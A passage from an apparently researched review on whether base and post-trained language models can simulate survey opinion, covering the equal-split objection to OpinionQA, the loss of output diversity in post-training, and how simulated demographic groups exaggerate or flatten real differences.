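The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. The table shows how closely three OpenAI models matched some of these groups, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

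| Group | ada (base, 350 million parameters) | davinci (base, 175 billion) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained, 175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate degree | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
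| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Post-training did not always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the base models. Some groups matched poorly with every model, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons.

Two things about the scores don't fit the natural explanation that Santurkar and colleagues suggested, which is that the base models resembled one another because they had all trained on snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar pools of writers. First, the corpus evidence would not lead anyone to expect a match with people who left school early and earn little. Second, ada, the smallest model in the study, scored higher than davinci with every group in the table, although davinci is 500 times larger and much better at predicting text. If the scores measured what a model had learned about Americans, davinci should have scored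 higher.

### The equal-split objection

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offered a simpler explanation. They asked 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and, like Santurkar and colleagues, measured first-token probabilities. The survey's 2019 data cover about 3.2 million people, so the human answers are known very precisely.

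Census questions are useful here because their correct answer distributions differ so much. Americans split almost evenly on whether they are male or female, while nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how evenly the answers to each question were spread using normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split equally. Entropy varied widely across questions in the human data but much less for any one base model, which suggested that the content of the question had little influence on the model's answers.

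The position and label of an option strongly influenced the models' answers. All the models were substantially biased for or against the letter A, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to choose it almost regardless of what it stood for. Reversing the options on the question about sex could change GPT-2's simulated population from mostly one sex to mostly the other.

To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in many orders, usually every possible one, and averaged the answers. A model that gives A 55%, B 25%, C 15% and D 5%, whatever the options are, seems to have a clear opinion when the question is asked in a single order. Across all the orders, each answer appears equally often beside each letter, so each averages 25%. A model that responded to the content would keep some preference after the averaging. The base models kept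 almost none, and their entropy was close to 1 on every question, whatever their size.

As in the earlier example, a model that splits its answers equally among four options scores 0.83 against a public split 40/30/20/10, about as much as the best base-model scores in the table above. The same equal split scores 0.95 against a divided group at 30/25/25/20 and 0.70 against a more united group at 60/25/10/5. A researcher could conclude that the model represents the first group better, although the whole difference comes from how much each group's members disagree.

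Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the Pew questions from OpinionQA, with newer models that included Llama 2 and Llama 3. Alignment was again higher for groups whose answers were more evenly spread. Low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the answers closest to an equal split within their categories. People aged 65 and over and widowed people gave the answers furthest from it. Base models had seemed to represent the first set of groups best and the second set worst.

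The original study offers some support for this account. As a check, Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, using one random order for each question, and found that the overall trends held. But an equal split among the options would produce the same ranking of groups however the options were ordered. The shuffle also removed most of the difference between the base models. Among Southerners, ada's lead over davinci fell from 0.033 to 0.011. Overall, the four base models scored between 0.804 and 0.814, although they came from two companies and differed greatly in size.

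The equal-split account also explains why the apparent match was so inconsistent. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group closest to a base model overall was also the closest on only 56% to 62% of topics. If the model splits its probability evenly among the answers, the closest group on each topic is the one most evenly divided on it, which can differ from topic to topic. A model that reflected the views of a particular kind of person would be expected to match that group more consistently.

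### The same question across countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The paper measures similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which, like total variation distance, ignores the order of the answer options.

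The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak these languages. When the prompt asked how someone from a given country would answer, the model's answers moved towards that country's but often overshot. When asked about Russians, the model gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, an answer that only about 31% of Russians gave.

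Durmus and colleagues did not report results for a base model, although their study is often taken as evidence about training data. They tested one Anthropic model that had been post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and North Americans had supplied most of the feedback, so either could account for the skew. They also varied the amount of feedback training and found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. That hints that pretraining played a part, but a comparison with the base model would be stronger evidence.

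The model was also very confident, which an equal split can't explain. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reran GlobalOpinionQA with other models and 60 national populations. As in the American data, models tended to be more similar to countries whose people were more evenly split, particularly once option order was randomised. So a base model's apparent agreement with a country may largely reflect how divided that country's people are. The evidence that corpora underrepresent much of the world is more direct, because it comes from counting pages rather than from models' survey answers.

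### What remains of the original findings

The objection undermines the claim that base models reflect the opinions of low-income or moderate Americans, but not the main negative result. If a base model's answers are close to an equal split, they are still further from the American public's than those of any of the 60 groups.

The shift after post-training is harder to judge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the apparent move towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be a product of labelling bias. But the entropy of post-trained models' answers varied much more from question to question than base models' did, so the questions' content had some effect. In Santurkar and colleagues' shuffled test, text-davinci-003 still scored higher with agnostics (0.706) than with Protestants (0.675), while ada scored higher with Protestants (0.810) than with agnostics (0.783). The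 test used only one random order per question, which is a weak control, but the reversal is hard to explain by an equal split between answer options alone.

A model can respond to a question's content and still be inaccurate. GPT-4 came closer to the census than any other model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, yet it was closer to the census than to an equal split across the answer choices on only 6 of the 25 questions. Post-training clearly brought answers closer to the census only in the larger models they tested.

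The objection also concerns only one way of reading out a distribution, multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results with several wordings of the prompt, but all of them used this format. A base model may encode a good deal about public opinion without that information affecting the probability it gives to an answer letter such as B. In Argyle and colleagues' study of votes, GPT-3 completed a sentence with a candidate's name, and its answers varied strongly with the backstory in the prompt. Tests in which base models reply in free text also avoid the bias from option order.

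Newer base models may also be better at using the letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models favour A because the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appears only at sufficient scale. Olmo 3's larger base model scores 84% on the social science part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its midtraining included millions of quiz questions, so it can clearly connect a letter to a fact. But quiz questions have one right answer, so a high score doesn't show whether the model can spread its probability over the letters as a population would. The most informative test would use questions on which public opinion is lopsided and average over every order of the options. An equal split scores badly on those questions, so a base model could do well only by having learned which way people lean.

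## Does post-training help or harm the simulation of opinion?

Most studies that find fault with simulated respondents tested post-trained models, so they are weak evidence against base models if post-training causes the faults. Nearly all research that uses language models as stand-ins for human behaviour also relies on post-trained models, according to *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026). The choice is understandable because these models follow instructions and are easy to access.

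Researchers measure the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. The result depends on whether they collect many individual answers from the model (emulation) or ask it for the percentages directly (estimation).

### Three matched pairs

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three such pairs, one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 14 billion parameters and two from Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. They used 59 economic questions from a September 2019 Pew survey. Each model simulated the American public as a whole and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. For emulation, the base models continued an interview, and the post-trained models followed an instruction to answer as a survey participant.

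The table gives each model's average distance from the human answers over the seven simulations.

| Model | Emulation, TV | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TV | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
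| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, post-trained | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Equal split | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In every pair, the base model emulated opinion with less error than the post-trained model, for the whole public and for every group, on both measures. The post-trained models' answers were also more repetitive, with 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word sequences as the base models' answers, even though the researchers had increased the randomness to encourage variety.

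The base models look less impressive beside an equal split. They beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 on TV. So they often gave an option the wrong share, but they tended to put the misplaced probability on nearby options. On TV, they won all six comparisons for Democrats and very liberal people and lost all six for Republicans and very conservative people. They were slightly more accurate about the left, but most of the difference in wins arose because people on the left gave more lopsided answers, which made the equal split a worse guess for them.

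With no group in the prompt, the base models' TV was 0.24 to 0.25, about the same as the equal split's 0.25. Their Wasserstein distance was clearly better, at 0.39 to 0.40 compared with 0.55 for the equal split. However, a model that favours the middle of the scale on every question can also do well on this measure, and Grief-Albert and colleagues used only the equal split as a reference.

The differences between groups are better evidence that the base models had learned something about opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of the six groups in both the human and the simulated answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones. Base models shrank the distances to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. For the largest base model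 and its post-trained version, the correlations were nearly equal (0.61 and 0.59), so the post-trained model ordered the distances about as well as the base model and mainly got their size wrong.

The post-trained models estimated public opinion more accurately than their base models in the two larger pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter pair was practically tied. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026, was the most accurate of all. On TV, post-trained Qwen3 and the larger post-trained Olmo also gave estimates closer to the public than any base model's emulation. Someone who wants only a topline would therefore do better to ask a capable post-trained model for it, but a base model is the better choice when the individual answers matter, as in a simulated interview or discussion.

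The emulation test gave base and post-trained models different prompts, and the model that sorted the free-text replies discarded many of the base models' replies as unusable, so the comparison was not perfectly even. However, base models also did better in a check that used answer letters instead of free text. This was true at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although the 14-billion base model was hardly better than an equal split across the answer options.

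### Describing a distribution without being able to sample it

Post-trained models can fail to reproduce a distribution of opinion even when they can describe it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, on 100 questions from OpinionQA. The model answered each question as 100 personas with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 20 of the questions and five personas, it answered the same question as the same persona 50 times, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time.

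Silicon sampling treats each answer as a random draw from the opinions of everyone who fits the persona's description. Many thousands of Americans fit a description with six traits, and they disagree with one another. A persona that always gives the same answer, as one person might, implies that they all agree.

The pooled answers of the 100 personas had an average TV of 0.46 from Pew's results. When Jang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o once for the public's percentages, with no personas, the TV fell to 0.22. Copying the personas from the people who had answered each Pew question did not reduce the personas' TV (0.48), so the mix of personas did not explain the error. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, they were closer to Pew's results than the personas' answers were (0.34 against 0.49).

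Meister and colleagues had already called this problem the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". They asked five post-trained models both to state percentages and to simulate sequences of 30 answers. The sequences had 9% to 44% more error than the stated percentages, depending on the model.

The gap also appears outside opinion questions. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls.

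Raising the temperature setting, which flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token, cannot fix such extreme cases. On some of these tasks, the top token was over a million times as probable as the runner-up. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2.

### Where in training the variety goes

Jang and colleagues also used stated targets, such as a fair coin, to compare base and post-trained models. In OLMo-2, the average TV from the target rose at every stage:

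| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average TV from the stated target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference tuning | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Extra training alone does not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with far more pretraining, much of it on code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the ordinary base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

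Base models also sampled imperfectly. Jang and colleagues compared three of them with their post-trained versions. The base models had an average TV of about 0.2, and each had a TV of at least 0.3 on both uneven five-way targets. Because the prompt stated the target, these tests measure whether a model can follow a given distribution, not whether it has learned the distribution of opinion in a real public.

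Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied whole texts instead of single choices. They generated 16 replies to each prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, a version that reasons step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, which trained it on reasoning written by only two other models. The ordinary chat version, whose fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources, lost 38% in that stage and another 23% of the original variety in preference tuning. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety.

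In contrast, versions that skipped both stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety on average. The loss therefore depends heavily on the training recipe and its examples. Karouzos and colleagues found some of the largest losses on a set of prompts about contested values, where the reasoning version lost 78%. Switching off its written reasoning did not bring the variety back.

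These figures do not measure how accurately a model reflects public opinion, because varied replies can still come in the wrong proportions. But a model that nearly always gives the same reply cannot simulate a public whose opinions are divided.

### Questions that unite and divide people

The cost of lost variety should depend on how much people disagree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested this with 45 models and 20 datasets, which ranged from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and risky choices. Their score compares a model's TV with that of an equal split:

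score = 100 × (1 − model's TV ÷ equal split's TV)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than an equal split scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. The best ordinary base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.9, and ten models scored below zero.

In 13 matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. Beyond that point, the base models did better.

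Hu and colleagues took first-token probabilities from base models but asked post-trained models to state percentages. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the difference between emulation and estimation. When they took first-token probabilities from the post-trained models as well, those models' scores dropped sharply, in many cases far below zero.

The equal-split objection from the census tests also applies here, because an even spread over the answer letters is nearly right whenever people are evenly divided. Several base models scored close to zero overall, including Llama 3.1 70B at 1.2, so their advantage on divisive questions may require little information about opinion. The objection is weaker against the post-trained models' gains on consensus questions, where an equal split does badly and a model has to predict which way people lean.

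### One persona, or just less spread?

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer an explanation based on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training settles the model into a single character, the assistant. When a researcher asks for a Republican's views, the model then gives the assistant's impression of a Republican, which is less varied than what Republicans write. The same account explains the good estimates, since a helpful assistant answers factual questions as accurately as it can.

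They also consider a simpler explanation, that post-training just lowers entropy by concentrating probability on the most likely answers. Hu and colleagues point to the difference in training objectives. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for settling on one high-scoring answer, even with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

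Much of the evidence fits the simpler explanation. GPT-4o's trouble with random numbers involves no persona. Meister and colleagues cut GPT-4's average total variation distance from 0.55 to 0.27 just by flattening its token probabilities, although this barely helped Llama 3 70B (0.50 to 0.47).

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) had models predict a person's World Values Survey answers from some of that person's other answers. The post-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 12B chose correctly 40.4% of the time, close to the base model's 42.1%. But post-training made the model far too confident in its guesses, so the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer was under 2%, compared with about 22% for the base model.

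Even the exaggerated group differences could come from lower entropy. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a model that always gives each group's most common answer turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the true figures are 80% and 60%, the same model gives 100% for both groups and the gap disappears. The doubling that Grief-Albert and colleagues found therefore does not show that an assistant is playing the other characters.

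But post-training does more than lower entropy. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models predicted the participants' responses better than post-trained models in almost every direct comparison. They also found that accuracy fell, so post-training must have changed some of the models' top choices. Sharpening the probabilities alone would have left those choices, and therefore accuracy, unchanged.

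Instruction tuning had a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. But the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved with each generation.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training may also move a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of and away from what they do. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games, where people bluff and retaliate. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models in games played only once, and about twice as often on choices between lotteries, where textbook reasoning describes people better.

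None of these experiments was an opinion poll, but if the same thing happens with opinions, post-trained models should do worst on views that an assistant would avoid expressing. Hu and colleagues found this pattern on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes, where even the best models' predictions were often worse than assuming an equal split across the answers.

### Attempts to restore the spread

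Since the damage depends on the training method, a different method might avoid it. Sorensen and colleagues developed one that uses more than 40 data sources, including surveys, individual preferences and random draws. Each training example describes a source and then lists many of its outputs in random order. The model learns to predict each output, but not the description. Because many different outputs could come next, the model predicts best when its probabilities match how often the source produces each one.

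This method, Spectrum Tuning, was tested on seven datasets that were not used in its training. Across three model families, ordinary post-training made the match with the target distribution worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning matched the target better than the base model did in ten comparisons, tied with it in ten and did worse in one.

Spectrum Tuning also raised the share of probability that models put on valid answers, from about half in the base models to over 90%. The resulting models are weaker than ordinary post-trained ones on general tests of ability. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma and Llama improved modestly over their base models, and Qwen did not improve.

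Binz and colleagues report a similar success with Centaur, a Llama model further trained on people's choices in experiments. It predicted behaviour in unfamiliar experiments better than its base model did. Training a model further to predict people can thus make it more like them.

Other repairs don't change the model. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona description from one call to the next. This reduced GPT-4o's TV from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 for stated percentages. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the extra variety was not just noise.

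Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used human survey data to correct a model's output. They fitted a regression to predict the human percentages from the model's on some questions, then applied it to others. Alignment scores rose by 16.3% on average, and one to ten human distributions were enough to improve them.

Part of this gain may depend little on the models. Kambhatla and colleagues report 15 corrected scores on the World Values Survey for prompts that name no group, one for each combination of five leading models and three read-out methods. Nine of the scores are identical, at 80.3%. That would happen if the regression gave every option the same share regardless of the model's output.

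### What small models leave open

The largest models in the direct comparisons of emulation and estimation have 32 billion parameters, and Jang and colleagues' base models had only 7 or 8 billion. Companies do not release the base versions of their frontier models. Even Alibaba, which publishes many base models, has not released those of the largest models in its latest Qwen generations. Lam and colleagues found in Singapore that a frontier model, GPT-5.4, still understates disagreement, but outside researchers therefore cannot test whether its base model would do better.

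Another problem is that Grief-Albert and colleagues compared survey answers from 2019 with models whose training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of what they count as error may be a real change in opinion. This affects both models in a pair, so it casts more doubt on the size of the errors than on the base models' lead at emulation.

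## Do simulated groups keep their real differences and their real disagreement?

A simulation can correctly estimate the topline, the result for the whole population, while getting every group wrong. Those errors matter little to someone who only wants the topline, but they matter a great deal to the claim that the simulation represents people, which requires preserving their disagreements.

A model can match a poll's overall result and still misrepresent the groups within it. It can get a group's average answer wrong, make the gap between two groups too large or too small, or understate within-group spread, which is how much members of a group disagree with each other.

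### A correct total with the wrong parts

Suppose that a population consists of two equal groups, and that 60% of the first and 40% of the second favour a policy. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The variance of the answers, a standard measure of disagreement, is then p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. The topline is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It has two parts:

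total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

Within each group, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Nearly all the disagreement in this population is between members of the same group.

Suppose a model has everyone in the first group say yes and everyone in the second say no. The topline and total variance are still correct, at 50% and 0.25, but the variance within groups has fallen from 0.24 to zero. The table also shows two other faulty simulations.

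| | Yes, first group | Yes, second group | Topline | Gap | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Groups pushed apart | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Groups pulled together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both groups too favourable | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

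A researcher who checked only the topline and the total variance would accept the two simulations that get the gap badly wrong and reject the one that gets it right.

On a yes-or-no question, the share of a group who say yes determines the variance of its answers, so a simulation can't lose variance without also changing the average. This isn't true of questions with more options. For example, if half of a group strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, simulated members who all pick the midpoint have the right average but no disagreement.

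### Early evidence of lost disagreement

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, tested ChatGPT, a post-trained model, with personas copied from real ANES respondents in 2016 and 2020. They asked each persona for feeling thermometer scores, which rate how warmly someone feels towards a social or political group. The average scores were close to the real ones, but the simulated scores varied less. The regression coefficients, which estimate the gap in answers between groups that differ on one trait but are alike on the others, were also often wrong. The same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period.

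Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) write in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later research has generally cited Bisbee and colleagues' study as an example of how well models reproduce toplines.

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a model's answers resemble those of any particular social group. They too found that the answers varied little on each topic, and that the errors were large and changed direction from one topic to the next. The model did not consistently resemble any one group.

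*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes a pattern that would produce this result. It cites earlier work in which the error for a group depended largely on how far the group's real answer was from the model's average answer. A model that answers almost identically for everyone will seem accurate about the groups that happen to be close to that answer, and those groups will change with the topic. The equal-split objection to the OpinionQA results works the same way, with an even spread over the options in place of the model's average answer.

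Multiple-choice answers show only part of how a model portrays a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, studied written answers. They reasoned that online text rarely identifies its author's demographic group, so a model may learn about a group as much from outsiders' descriptions as from members' own writing. They compared text from four post-trained models, including GPT-4, with what members of a group wrote about themselves and what outsiders wrote when imitating them.

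Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson used six measures and four models, which gave 24 comparisons for each persona on one type of question. The text was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision, 16 for a non-binary person and 23 for a white person. On another type of question, the effect for a white person mostly disappeared (15 of 48 comparisons), but the models now misportrayed women in 26 of 48 and members of Generation Z in 27. The researchers suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders discuss more than members do. If so, the problem starts in the pretraining corpus and should affect base models too, although they did not test any.

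They use "flattening" to mean portraying a group as more uniform than it is. Some later papers use the same word to mean shrinking the gaps between groups.

### Worse than giving every group the average

The simplest alternative to simulating groups is to assign every group the survey's overall average, which requires no knowledge of how they differ. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared this approach with persona prompts given to three leading models and found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the average. The human answers came from ten high-quality surveys of Americans and Canadians, on topics including health, employment, crime and politics. Ratto grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Companies offer such models only in post-trained form.

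*Population Fidelity* reports a similar result. The survey average matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 test configurations. It contains no information about group differences, yet it scored between 0.85 and 0.92 on the paper's accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect. So a model may score high on group accuracy only because its answers are close to the survey average.

A model can be less accurate than the average and still contain information about the groups. In the worked example, giving both groups 50% is wrong by 10 points for each. A model that answers 70% and 30% is also wrong by 10 points for each. One that answers 75% and 25% is wrong by 15, although both models have the right topline and the right group in the lead. When the topline is right, a model is less accurate than the average if it more than doubles the real gap between the groups.

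But exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because Ratto found that the models rarely got right which groups differed most. In 30 of the configurations in *Population Fidelity*, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns of differences was zero or barely negative, so the simulated pattern was essentially unrelated to the real one rather than reversed.

### Which groups fare worst

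Pew Research Center tested digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. It gave a post-trained language model the demographic profile and earlier answers of each member of its survey panel and had the model complete new questionnaires as that person. This is a demanding test because Pew could compare every twin with a respondent recruited through random sampling. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal, which leaves almost no room for disagreement within any group.

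Ratto also found larger errors for disadvantaged groups, namely people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. The three models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about that group by changing the model.

Shor and colleagues looked at rarer combinations of traits. They had 18 off-the-shelf models, from commercial systems to ones small enough to run locally, play respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey with over 17,000 participants. The models followed role-playing instructions, as post-trained models do. The researchers used 30 policy questions and chose the 2021 survey because they were reasonably sure that every model's training data extended that far.

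The models beat random guessing, and larger ones generally did better. Their answers depended heavily on the respondent's party, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. Accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans, for whom stereotypes about party and race suggest different answers. This weakens a common argument for silicon sampling, that it could supply the opinions of people pollsters struggle to reach.

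Toplines are a poor check on errors of this kind. If a group makes up 1% of a sample, a 30-point error in its answers moves the topline by only 0.3 points.

Shor and colleagues also found that changing only the order in which the prompt listed facts about a respondent could move a topline by 10 points or more. Facts such as race and age have no natural order, so researchers can't use the population to decide which order is correct. Averaging over many orders would give a steadier figure, but it wouldn't show that the figure was right.

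### Pushed apart or pulled together?

The Pew twins exaggerated the gaps between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same with four post-trained models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Meta's Llama. The study used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The personas contained only demographic facts, which for Americans included party and political views.

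Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's answers is explained by the group they belong to. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. In a test based on how companies choose which customers to target, the models made gaps between groups two to four times too large. The most capable models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest models did.

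*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that the typical simulated gap between groups was about a fifth as large as the real one in each of two surveys. Its main tests used eleven post-trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 63 questions on economic inequality as 1,000 members of Pew's panel, and 27 questions on national identity and citizenship as 1,513 Americans from another survey. Each prompt contained 15 demographic facts about a real respondent and eight of that person's answers to other questions.

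White respondents in Pew's panel were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Some gaps changed direction. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that ensuring retired people have enough income is not the federal government's job, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say this.

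Since all these models were post-trained, post-training alone can't explain why the two papers disagree. Their methods differ in several ways that could.

The measure itself may account for part of the jump from 1.5% to 67%, because the share of variation that a group explains depends on the spread within groups as well as the gap between them. Suppose two equal groups average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance within them is 1, so group membership explains 0.04 ÷ 1.04, or about 4%. If a model keeps the same averages, and so the same gap of 0.4, but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2, the variance within groups falls to 0.04 and group membership explains 50%. This effect doesn't account for the gaps that Chen and colleagues measured directly and still found too large.

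Standardising can hide the same problem. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) divides gaps in the human answers by the standard deviation of those answers, and does the same for the simulated answers. A model that halved both the gap and the standard deviation would appear to get the gap exactly right.

Wang, Shan and Ku kept only pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points. This suits a study of whether models preserve real differences, but it leaves out gaps that appear only in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues found that in up to 41% of cases on the World Values Survey, models produced a split between groups that did not exist among real people.

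The read-out method can also determine whether a model understates or exaggerates the difference between groups. Suppose the real shares answering yes are 60% in one group and 40% in the other, and a model gives yes probabilities of 55% and 45%. Averaging the probabilities, as Wang, Shan and Ku did, halves the gap to 10 points. Taking only the most likely answer for each simulated person widens it to 100. Chen and colleagues asked for a single answer in one of their prompts, and post-trained models tend to give the most likely answer nearly every time. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) studies a related conflict, in which the answer with the highest token probability differs from the one to which the model assigns the highest stated percentage, for the same group and question.

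Finally, how models distort group differences depends on the topic. Ratto found that the same models exaggerated differences on some topics and shrank them on others. Wang, Shan and Ku's models reproduced 76% of the gaps in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Income gaps came out at 71% of their real size, while the typical gap in attitudes between religious groups vanished. But models do not always preserve differences in circumstances. Ratto's erased differences in people's reports of their access to services and other everyday experiences.

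There is less evidence on base models. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison, base models understated the distances between groups, whereas post-trained models overstated them. But that study covered only economic questions, and the results for post-trained models show how easily another topic or read-out method could reverse the direction of the error.

### Gaps that come from the label

Even a gap of the right size may not come from the people the simulation is supposed to represent. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by keeping each respondent's eight real answers in the prompt but attaching the demographic profile of another respondent, chosen at random. They then grouped the simulated answers both by the profile in the prompt and by the respondent's true characteristics. If a model relied mainly on what the person had said, its answers would still differ by the true characteristics.

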